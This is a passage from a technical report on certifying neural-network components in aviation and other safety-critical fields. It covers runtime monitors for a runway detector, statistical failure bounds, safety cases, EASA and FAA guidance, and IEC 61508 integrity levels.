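A detector can also behave erratically just outside the domain. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to report only runways for which the aircraft was inside the domain. When the aircraft was just outside, with an angle or distance exceeding its limit by up to a factor of two, the detector still reported 57% of runways, so it did not reliably find or ignore them. Including such cases as targets in training raised the share to 95%, so one remedy is to train and test on a margin around the domain.

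The description of the domain may be incomplete. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that EASA asks for two descriptions. The first covers the operating conditions of the whole system. The second covers the learned component in more detail and helps developers check whether their data are complete. For the runway detector, the first might specify clear daylight, and the second might add the height of the sun and the brightness of the image. A condition that neither description mentions, such as dirt on the lens, counts as inside the domain by default.

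Even a clearly described domain needs checking against the data. Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 training images in the first LARD dataset with a domain based on a published one for the same task, and found that only 64% of the images lay inside it.

Real images of bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a test set of 101 real fog images. A detector that made no errors on them could still have a failure probability of up to 2.9% in fog, at 95% confidence.

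### How runtime monitors perform

A runtime monitor can reduce the harm from bad inputs by rejecting them or the outputs they lead to. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds and built one of each for their runway detector:

- A domain monitor checks measured conditions against the stated limits. Theirs used the aircraft's position and angles, which in flight would come from sensors other than the camera. It couldn't check the weather, because the dataset did not record it.
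- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. Theirs measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and number of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme by the standards of the training images.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network itself is going wrong. Theirs recorded the range of certain internal values during correct detections and rejected outputs with values outside that range.

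The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, far more than any regulator would accept in service. The detector was small, and the test was strict because a box had to overlap the true one by 70%. The next table shows the monitors' results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate on the accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
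| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

The monitors caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same share of images at random, 41%, would have caught about 41% of them. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than chance on these images, while the model-scope monitor did about twice as well as chance. With all three in place, the network was only slightly more likely to be right on an accepted image than on an image with no monitoring.

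The results change when the images are visibly damaged. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness at three strengths. The next table gives selected results for the out-of-distribution monitor.

| Change to the images | Images with errors | Errors the monitor missed | Correct outputs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 63% | 41% |
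| Heavy fog | 29% | 4% | 94% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 39% | 85% | 22% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% | 100% |

In heavy fog or noise, the monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting nearly every image. That is reasonable in conditions the system was never meant for. Moderate blur is more worrying because it almost doubled the error rate and the monitor missed 85% of the errors. The model-scope monitor missed between 73% and 94% of the errors in the four altered conditions.

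Other monitors use knowledge of the task. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that a network may be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. They therefore adapted a check that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal:

1. The network predicts where known points on the runway, such as its corners, appear in the image, and how uncertain each prediction is.
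2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these points.
3. It calculates where the points should appear from there.
4. If the predicted and calculated points differ by more than the stated uncertainties can explain, it rejects the output.

This catches a corner that doesn't fit the shape of the runway. But four corners supply only eight numbers, and the software uses six to work out the aircraft's three position coordinates and three angles. The check can detect only errors that show up in the remaining two. If the network shifts all four corners in a way that matches a different position, the points fit perfectly and the check passes. Valentin and colleagues tested their fault detection on artificial mispredictions, which may not resemble the network's own mistakes.

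### Evidence for the monitor

The risk budget for the runway detector assumed that a monitor misses 1 error in 100. The three monitors in Dario and colleagues' main test missed 52 in 100 between them. With that miss rate, the budget would allow the detector to fail on only about 2 approaches in a million, instead of 1 in 10,000. The test figures are per image rather than per approach, so they can't be used directly in the budget, but they show that a developer cannot assume a miss rate of 1%.

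A small miss rate is hard to demonstrate because the monitor must be tested on the detector's failures, and a good detector rarely fails. By the zero-failure rule, a developer needs 299 independent failures, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1%. A detector that fails once in 10,000 approaches would need about 3 million approaches to produce that many failures. Developers can provoke failures by altering images, but the result then applies only to provoked failures.

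The mixture example shows how well the monitor would have to perform. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which 0.1% of inputs lie outside the domain and the detector misses 10% of those.

| Share of these failures that the monitor misses | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Half | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

To show the last miss rate, the monitor would have to catch every one of about 300,000 independent out-of-domain failures. For a target near 10⁻⁴ per approach, a moderately good monitor is useful. For 10⁻⁹, nobody could collect the evidence, so engineers would need to add a safeguard whose reliability they can establish in some other way.

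### What happens after an error

When a monitor rejects an output, a fallback has to guide the aircraft, such as a radio landing beam, a pilot, or a simple function that makes the aircraft climb away and try again. The fallback must be available at that moment, take over quickly enough, and not fail for the same reason as the detector. Low cloud, for example, can hide the runway from both the camera and the pilot, and shared failures like this undermine a fault tree.

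False alarms also carry risk, because they make the system rely on the fallback more often. If a monitor interrupts 40% of approaches and the fallback fails on 1 in 1,000 of those, the fallback fails on 4 in 10,000 of all approaches, which is four times the failure rate that the detector's threshold allows. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

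Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more errors through, so engineers have to measure both rates and enter them in the fault tree. A tracker that tolerates a few rejected frames would help if the rejections are scattered and not concentrated on particular approaches.

The safety analysis may also rely on a pilot to correct wrong guidance, as it did for the advisory version of Daedalean's landing system. Pilots who have watched thousands of correct approaches may check the guidance less carefully. An applicant could test this in a flight simulator by showing pilots occasional wrong guidance and recording how often they notice it in time.

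### Changes after approval

A network's surroundings can change even when the network is frozen. Airports repaint runways and install new lights, and airlines replace cameras and windscreens. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more where an airport had renewed the markings. A landing system that compares the image with such a database could get worse without any change to its software.

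The network may also change. Developers may gather data in service and replace one frozen model with another, as Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) note in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report written partly to inform the FAA. The new model then needs its own test, like any retrained network.

Recording data in service helps with both kinds of change. If the aircraft stores the camera images, the detector's outputs, the monitor's decisions and the position according to other instruments, engineers can find the detector's errors after each flight. In a fleet of 50 aircraft that each make four approaches a day, or 200 in total, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach would mean a detector failure about every 50 days. If the probability rose to 10⁻³, failures would come about every five days and engineers would notice within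 weeks, but they would not notice a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ because failures would still be too rare to observe.

Recording is most useful if the operator introduces the system in stages. In the first stage, the detector runs but nothing uses its output, and pilots land with their existing instruments. The same fleet would complete 30,000 approaches in 150 days without exposing anyone to the detector's errors. The records would also show how often aircraft leave the operational domain, how long errors last and how often the monitor raises false alarms. The earlier calculations used assumed values for all three.

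The detector could then advise pilots in good visibility, and later guide landings while a pilot watches. Each stage provides evidence only about its own conditions, so two years of daylight approaches would not support a claim about landing at night. Staged introduction also cannot demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the system and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Each premise needed to infer safe operation from a verified bound becomes a claim in the argument, so an assessor can see which premises lack support.

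Agogino and colleagues describe evidence that such an argument could use, concentrating on frozen networks. At the component level, the evidence should show that the component contributes correctly to the aircraft's functions and does not contribute to failure conditions. The evidence covers the component's development, from requirements and data through the trained model to the executable version and its integration into the aircraft.

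The next table sketches a case for the runway detector, using some of these kinds of evidence. The last column lists observations that should make an assessor doubt the claim.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure what matters | Error limits derived from the hazard assessment | Unsafe guidance from outputs that count as correct |
| The program on board matches the tested one | Tests of the final program on the flight computer | Different outputs for the same recorded image |
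| Test conditions match service | Comparison of test data with recorded approaches | A condition far more common in service than in the test |
| Errors are independent enough | Measured length of errors; results for each runway | Repeated failures at one airport |
| Inputs stay in the domain, or the monitor catches them | Recorded conditions; the monitor's measured miss rate | Failures in conditions that the domain does not mention |
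| The safeguards contain errors | Tests of the monitor, fallback and crew together | A detector and fallback that fail at the same time |
| Changes do not undo the evidence | Control of new versions; data from service | A rising rate of errors or alarms |

Some of these claims can be combined into a single figure. Suppose that the detector has to fail undetected on no more than 1 approach in 10,000. The developers complete 100,000 test approaches without a failure, which supports a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ inside the domain. They find that no group of conditions is more than twice as common in service as in the test, which doubles the limit to 6 × 10⁻⁵. Outside the domain, they accept the earlier figures of 0.1% of approaches and a 10% failure rate, and show that the monitor misses at most 40% of these failures. The total is:

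2 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ + 4 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

The detector just meets its threshold. The out-of-distribution monitor in Dario and colleagues' experiment would be good enough in heavy fog, where it missed 4% of errors, but not in light fog, where it missed 63%.

If each of the calculation's five inputs is a limit with 95% confidence, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%, because the 5% chances of error can add up. The developers also cannot put a number on every claim. For example, no test shows that the description of the domain is complete, so an assessor has to judge whether the developers searched thoroughly for missing conditions.

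Agogino and colleagues do not say how to determine a component's criticality, or how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality. They leave the second question to a later revision of their report.

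## How aviation regulators treat learned components

Regulators already accept statistical evidence for automatic landing, a function whose failure can destroy an aircraft. Conventional autopilots have landed airliners in fog for decades, steering by radio beams instead of camera images. Their developers use simulation to show that a bad landing is very unlikely, and flight tests to show that the simulation is realistic. Neither EASA nor the FAA has set a comparable pass mark for neural networks. Both leave the numbers to each project and want the first networks used in functions whose failure would do limited harm.

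### Automatic landing as a precedent

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, part of the current European rules for operating in poor visibility, lists five outcomes that an automatic landing system must avoid:

- touching down less than 60 m past the start of the runway
- touching down more than 823 m past the start, where the lighting of the touchdown zone ends
- touching down with the outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line, on a runway 45 m wide
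- exceeding the load that the structure is designed to carry in service
- banking steeply enough to endanger the aircraft

EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* requires the applicant to show that each outcome is "improbable" in two situations. In one, every variable, such as wind or aircraft weight, follows its expected distribution. In the other, one variable stays at its most critical value while the rest vary as expected. The accompanying guidance gives acceptable probabilities. For the touchdown limits, the usual figure in the first situation is about one in a million landings.

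A developer would need 3 million test landings to show this with 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule. Fitting a distribution to fewer test landings can't establish such a low probability on its own either. If touchdown points follow a normal distribution centred midway between 60 m and 823 m, a one-in-a-million chance of crossing each limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 80 m. A developer could estimate the standard deviation to within about 7% from a hundred test landings, but if it were 7% larger than 80 m, the chance of crossing each limit would be 4.5 in a million. A curve fitted to the test landings would have the same weakness as RoMA's fitted curve.

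The simulation provides the missing information because it rests on well-tested physics. The equations that describe an aircraft's response to a moderate gust also cover a strong one. The simulation has fairly few inputs, all physical quantities, and engineers can measure how often each value occurs. Landings usually get worse gradually as the wind strengthens, so flight tests in moderate wind can reveal a problem before any landing crosses a limit. The limits also apply to the landing itself, so nobody has to convert a score on images into a risk to the aircraft.

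The runway detector lacks most of these advantages. No short list of quantities captures everything that can change a camera image, and the network's errors can change suddenly between nearly identical images. Its developers could still use the same form of rule by limiting the position error at touchdown.

They could also copy the requirement to hold one variable at its worst value. A detector that always fails at one rarely used runway can meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ on its average failure probability, but its failure probability is 1 when that runway is held fixed.

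### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach to neural networks builds on development assurance. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, sets out objectives for applicants who want to use machine learning. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular project. Its term for a learned component is "AI/ML constituent", which means the items containing the model together with the ordinary processing of their inputs and outputs.

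EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component should then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and provide "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". The phrase "adequate level of confidence" closely follows the FAA's wording for development assurance. It refers to an engineering judgement that the work was thorough, not to the confidence level C of a statistical bound. The definition gives no values for the "specified" level of performance or for "sufficient" generalisation and robustness.

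Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the main steps would be:

1. Write the detector's requirements and describe its operational domain.
2. Collect and label images, check their quality and coverage, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
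3. Train candidate networks and use the validation images to choose among them.
4. Check the chosen network on the test images.
5. Turn the network into a program for the flight computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Test the installed program, then the complete system, against the original requirements.

The fourth step is the middle peak of the W. It lets developers reject a bad network before they have built the flight version.

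*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all potential applicants for certification. The next table summarises the paper's account of EASA's main objectives for data management (DM) and learning management (LM).

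| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define the required data quality, including completeness and correct labels, and check that the data meet it |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose suitable performance metrics and test the model against them on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them |
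| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds |
| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained model and the flight version, and show that performance has not suffered |

Applicants must also show that the model withstands noise and small input changes and behaves acceptably in abnormal conditions. Engineers and investigators need detailed explanations of the model's behaviour, while pilots need information in time to use it. The aircraft must record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

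EASA admits that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of these objectives. Where developers can't fully explain or verify a network, the agency expects them to address the remaining risk in other ways. For example, they could add a runtime monitor or limit when the crew may use the detector.

### Bounds without a pass mark

LM-04 requires a quantified bound on generalisation, but Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no required value or confidence level. They expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, such as measures of the network's complexity. Because complexity bounds are very loose for large networks, most of the support for the bound would have to come from held-out test data.

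According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), objectives DM-08 and LM-16 require evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the component's operational domain. A low average failure rate would therefore not be enough. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each box.

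Suppose the developers of the runway detector describe the domain by distance and angle of descent, and divide each into ten ranges, giving 100 boxes. With 299 failure-free tests in each box, or 29,900 in total, they could show with 95% confidence that the failure probability in any one box is at most 1%. If the boxes were equally common in service, the same tests would show that the average failure probability across all boxes is at most about 10⁻⁴, also with 95% confidence.

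The method becomes impractical when the domain has many dimensions. Dividing ten quantities into ten ranges each would produce 10 billion boxes, and 299 tests in each box would add up to about 3 trillion tests. Developers would have to justify using larger boxes or show that the detector behaves similarly in neighbouring ones.

Christensen and colleagues, who propose Safety Nets as a way to meet LM-04, argue that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives because no finite test set shows that every output is correct. They are right about finite test sets, but a limit on failure probability doesn't require every output to be correct. Their objection matters more for the coverage objectives, because an average can hide a gap in coverage.

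EASA's later statements also don't set a figure such as 0.9999, or a confidence level to go with it. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to "define measurable performance indicators". In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model works "at an appropriate level of performance", and wants the amount of evidence to be proportionate to the safety risk.

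The applicant must therefore propose and justify a threshold, starting from the hazard assessment. This lets the threshold reflect the safeguards around the component, but it also means that applicants' evidence can vary widely. One applicant could base its bound on 300 tests and another on 30,000, and both would have quantified generalisation. EASA's staff would have to judge whether each bound was tight enough for its use.

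### No learned items at levels A and B

The concept paper sets one firm limit, on assurance levels. For supervised learning, which uses data labelled with the correct answers, EASA will initially accept only components with no items at level A or B. Applicants have little operating experience to draw on, and some of the methods for meeting the objectives at these levels do not exist yet. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D, partly because methods for meeting LM-04 are even less mature. Similar limits apply to air traffic management.

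The advisory version of the runway detector, at level C, could qualify under this policy, but the version that lands the aircraft itself could not, because it is at level A.

This restriction also makes the numerical target much easier to demonstrate. A level C function can cause a major condition at worst, for which the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach if flights last two hours. If the detector used the whole allowance and had no safeguards, its developers could show that it meets the limit at 95% confidence with about 150,000 failure-free approaches. For a catastrophic condition, they would need about 1.5 billion. EASA doesn't justify its policy with this calculation, but the policy keeps networks in functions where direct testing can provide much of the evidence.

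EASA adds that applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items within a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level, and that an applicant can't assume a lower level just because the network is part of a larger system. On this reading, adding a monitor and a second guidance channel would relax the detector's failure probability threshold but not its assurance level.

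EASA rates a system's authority on a separate scale. A Level 1 system assists a person, who decides and acts. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all. An applicant has to state both the authority level and the assurance level, because a system with little authority may still cause serious harm if a pilot acts on its advice.

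### From guidance to binding rules

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. The next table shows where the main texts stood in autumn 2026.

| Text | Status | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, mainly supervised |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025; awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
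| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Published as a draft on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| Second regulatory proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | Will apply the general requirements to each area of aviation |

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, a draft rule that EASA publishes for comment. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems. The proposal would turn those requirements into detailed specifications for aviation. EASA told Halldale that it is deliberately limiting criticality at first, which continues the cautious policy of the concept paper. The proposal also rules out learning in service for certified systems, so developers would retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

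Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. On 10 September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) still described it as a future step. EASA states that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

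More autonomous systems may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or remotely supervised Level 3 systems before 2035. He gave a date of 2050 for systems that a person cannot override. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also told Halldale that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. If applied strictly, that test would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed.

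Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to the systems that Mitchell expects later. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, the draft introduces a principle called net safety benefit. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step. A governance board would decide each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

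The argument for this is that certification normally considers only the harm a system can do when it fails. A runway detector that sometimes gives bad advice might still prevent more accidents than it causes, and strict requirements could keep it off aircraft that would benefit. But the applicant would have to estimate the number of accidents prevented, and those are rare events too. If the estimate was too optimistic, EASA would have relaxed its checks on the component for a benefit that does not exist. EASA told the Asian and Pacific regulators that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so it presumably intends the reduction to apply to the applicant's assurance work and not to the safety required of the aircraft.

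According to the same essay, the draft would also let applicants gather evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to collect data. This resembles the first stage of the runway detector's introduction.

### The unfinished joint standard

For conventional software, DO-178C gives manufacturers one process that both EASA and the FAA accept. The planned counterpart for machine learning is ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE started developing it in 2019.

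The draft follows the W-shaped process and adds a layer between the aircraft system and its individual software and hardware items. Developers would apply the new standard to the data, the training and the model, and existing standards such as DO-178C to the code and hardware that run the model. They would also have to show that the installed model performs like the trained one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testing individual items cannot show this, so developers have to check the model after integrating it into the wider system.

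The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the edition will also be limited to frozen models trained by supervised learning. The advisory version of the runway detector would fall within those limits.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when the group aimed to publish by the end of that year. Bezzecchi and colleagues later gave a date of mid-2026. The standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Documents with use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what reinforcement learning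 would require.

EASA worries that the delay will leave its new rules without an agreed method of compliance. It wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to draw on experience from certification projects.

The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

### The FAA's six characteristics

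In technical meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Applicants will have to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system complies. The next table gives the FAA's descriptions, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, and examples of how they might apply to the runway detector.

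| Characteristic | FAA's description | Possible evidence for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Distance between predicted and labelled runway corners |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational domain and outside it | Separate results for clear daylight and for fog |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Failure probability per approach |
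| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | A 95% limit on the failure probability, or a tested estimate of uncertainty for each output |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Movement of the predicted corners when noise is added |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Number of independent images in each part of the domain |

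The FAA's description of "level of confidence" is ambiguous. It could mean the confidence level of a bound on the detector's failure probability, which would describe the test as a whole, or the uncertainty that the network attaches to a single answer, which could help a monitor reject a particular image. An applicant and the FAA would need to agree on the meaning before discussing a value such as 0.9999.

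The FAA has good reason to want measurements of the finished model, because neural networks lack the track record that supports judging conventional software by its development process. Two teams could also follow the same process and produce networks with very different error rates. At levels C and D, developers can often measure whether the error rate is low enough.

Measurements are credible only if the development process is good. A test result is weak evidence if the developers trained on the test images, left out a common type of runway or installed a different version of the network. EASA's approach also includes measurements, since LM-04 and LM-05 concern the trained model's performance. For low-criticality systems, the FAA and EASA therefore differ mainly in how much they emphasize process and measurement. At levels A and B, testing can't establish the required failure rates, and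 nobody has yet shown that a particular learning process can make up for the missing evidence.

The disagreement could still be expensive, because manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same component if the FAA doesn't accept the joint standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, under which each authority can accept the other's findings. Meanwhile, they advise companies to develop components that can meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter on each point.

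### Approval case by case in the United States

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but no detailed certification rules for neural networks. It prefers to use existing procedures until a project shows that they are inadequate. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays frozen after deployment, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. The FAA wants to begin with narrow functions of low criticality, such as level D advisory functions. It also sees uncrewed aircraft, experimental aircraft and cargo flights as ways to gain experience at lower risk.

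When an applicant proposes something that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA can use an issue paper, which describes the certification question and records how the applicant and the FAA agree to resolve it. Both sides can learn from a real system this way, but their agreement does not automatically apply to other projects.

Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that requires much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is level D. Collins gave the FAA a paper covering the network's design and operational domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several of the FAA's technical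 standard orders, which set minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

The fact that the network was only part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance requirements Collins had to meet. Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as evidence that existing procedures can accommodate neural networks. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, but the approved issue paper supports a limited version of the claim, because it shows that the FAA and an applicant can agree on what evidence to provide for a simple adviser. An issue paper does not itself approve the product for installation.

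The cruise-level function was also an unusually easy case. Because a conventional algorithm already existed, the developers could presumably calculate the expected answer for as many test inputs as they liked. The runway detector has no such reference, so people or a simulator must supply the correct answer for each image. Success with the cruise-level adviser is therefore a poor guide to how the FAA would judge evidence for a camera system, especially one above level D.

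### A runway sign reader at three assurance levels

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, consider what the evidence for a camera system could look like. Their hypothetical system uses a neural network to find airport signs in images from a taxiing aircraft, and ordinary software to read the text. They describe three versions:

- One reads the signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them. It is level D.
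- One watches for signs such as "do not enter", warns the pilot and brakes if the pilot doesn't react. It is level C.
- One uses the signs to navigate an aircraft that taxis by itself. It is level A or B, depending on the type of aircraft.

All three versions use the same network component, with the same error rate.

Dmitriev and colleagues built a prototype and followed an adapted W-shaped process for the level D version. They treated the training images as part of the network's requirements and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. They argue that this approach can satisfy DO-178C at level D, where verification is mainly testing, with some reviews and checks of test coverage. Higher levels would need further safeguards.

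The system must find and identify signs with a precision of at least 95%, though Dmitriev and colleagues say they chose the numbers in their requirements arbitrarily. For the network, they define average precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present. That measure, usually called recall, does not count false detections, so a network that reported signs everywhere could score well if it also found the real ones. False detections would annoy the pilot in the level D version, but in the level C version a false "do not enter" sign could make the aircraft brake for no reason.

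The test data would also provide only weak support for the 95% requirement. The main dataset had 500 simulated images from four airports, with 150 set aside for testing. If these had been fresh and independent, with one sign in each, the network could have missed up to two signs and still met the requirement with 95% confidence. But Dmitriev and colleagues enlarged the dataset in stages until the network reached the desired precision on the test images, so those images influenced its development.

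They also took about 50 real images from cockpit videos. Even if the network had found every sign in 50 independent images, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would have been 5.8%, slightly too high to support the requirement. After the first tests, they trained the network further on these images, so any later test would need new ones. These gaps need not prevent certification of a level D system, because the rules don't require a calculated failure probability for a minor condition. The braking version would need stronger evidence, including a measured rate of false detections.

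## Numerical targets in nuclear, industrial, rail, road and medical regulation

Outside aviation, some official documents use a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, or a success rate of 0.9999. In industrial safety, it marks the boundary between two grades of safety function. In British nuclear regulation, it is the lowest failure probability that an operator can normally claim for a single computer-based safety system. Both uses predate any serious plan to put neural networks in these roles. Rail, road and medical regulators use other figures in other units, and only some of those figures apply to software errors.

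### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures, expressed as a probability per demand for functions needed no more than about once a year, and as a rate per hour for functions that act more often or continuously.

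| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A function that works on 0.9999 of demands is therefore at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If the demand comes once a year, it fails about once in 10,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, so the two columns roughly agree. But a function that fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour would fail about once every 14 months, which is too often even for SIL 1.

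The figures apply to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve. Engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware faults from the failure rates of the parts, but they do not calculate one for systematic faults, which include mistakes in the specification and the software. Instead, the standard lists techniques for avoiding and finding such faults, and recommends more of them, more strongly, at higher SILs. A SIL 3 certificate for software therefore means that its developers followed the methods for SIL 3, not necessarily that anyone measured how often it fails. Aviation's development assurance levels work in much the same way.

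The standard includes guidance on statistical testing. For SIL 4 functions that act on demand, it gives a figure of about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence, the same result as the zero-failure rule.

Neural networks fit poorly into this scheme because the recommended techniques assume a specification and readable code. The 2010 edition's advice against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above covers only the correction of faults while a system runs. The edition lists no techniques for a trained network that performs the safety function itself. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, does not consider neural networks in safety systems.

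The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sets no binding requirements and no maximum failure probability for a network. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards do not fully cover Class II, but developers can identify additional methods that would give enough assurance. No such methods are known for Class III. The report also distinguishes uses by how much the AI can affect safety, so a network that decides when to close a valve needs more scrutiny than one that engineers used to help design the valve.

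Fink and colleagues say that this report and two other recent documents, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/PAS 8800, recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. They describe three steps for arriving at something to verify:

1. A safety engineer states what must not happen, based on a risk analysis.
2. A control engineer turns this into limits on the system, for example that a temperature must never exceed 60°C.
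3. A specialist in formal methods translates the limits into mathematical statements that a verifier can check.

The steps often need repeating, partly because the three specialists use different terms. The third step is much harder when the network's outputs affect its later inputs. A proof about the network alone shows that it gives an acceptable command in each state, but whether the temperature stays below 60°C depends on how the plant responds to a long series of commands. Researchers at CERN have verified properties of a network that controls a cooling tower and whose inputs are physical quantities with known limits.

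### Britain's limit on reliability claims

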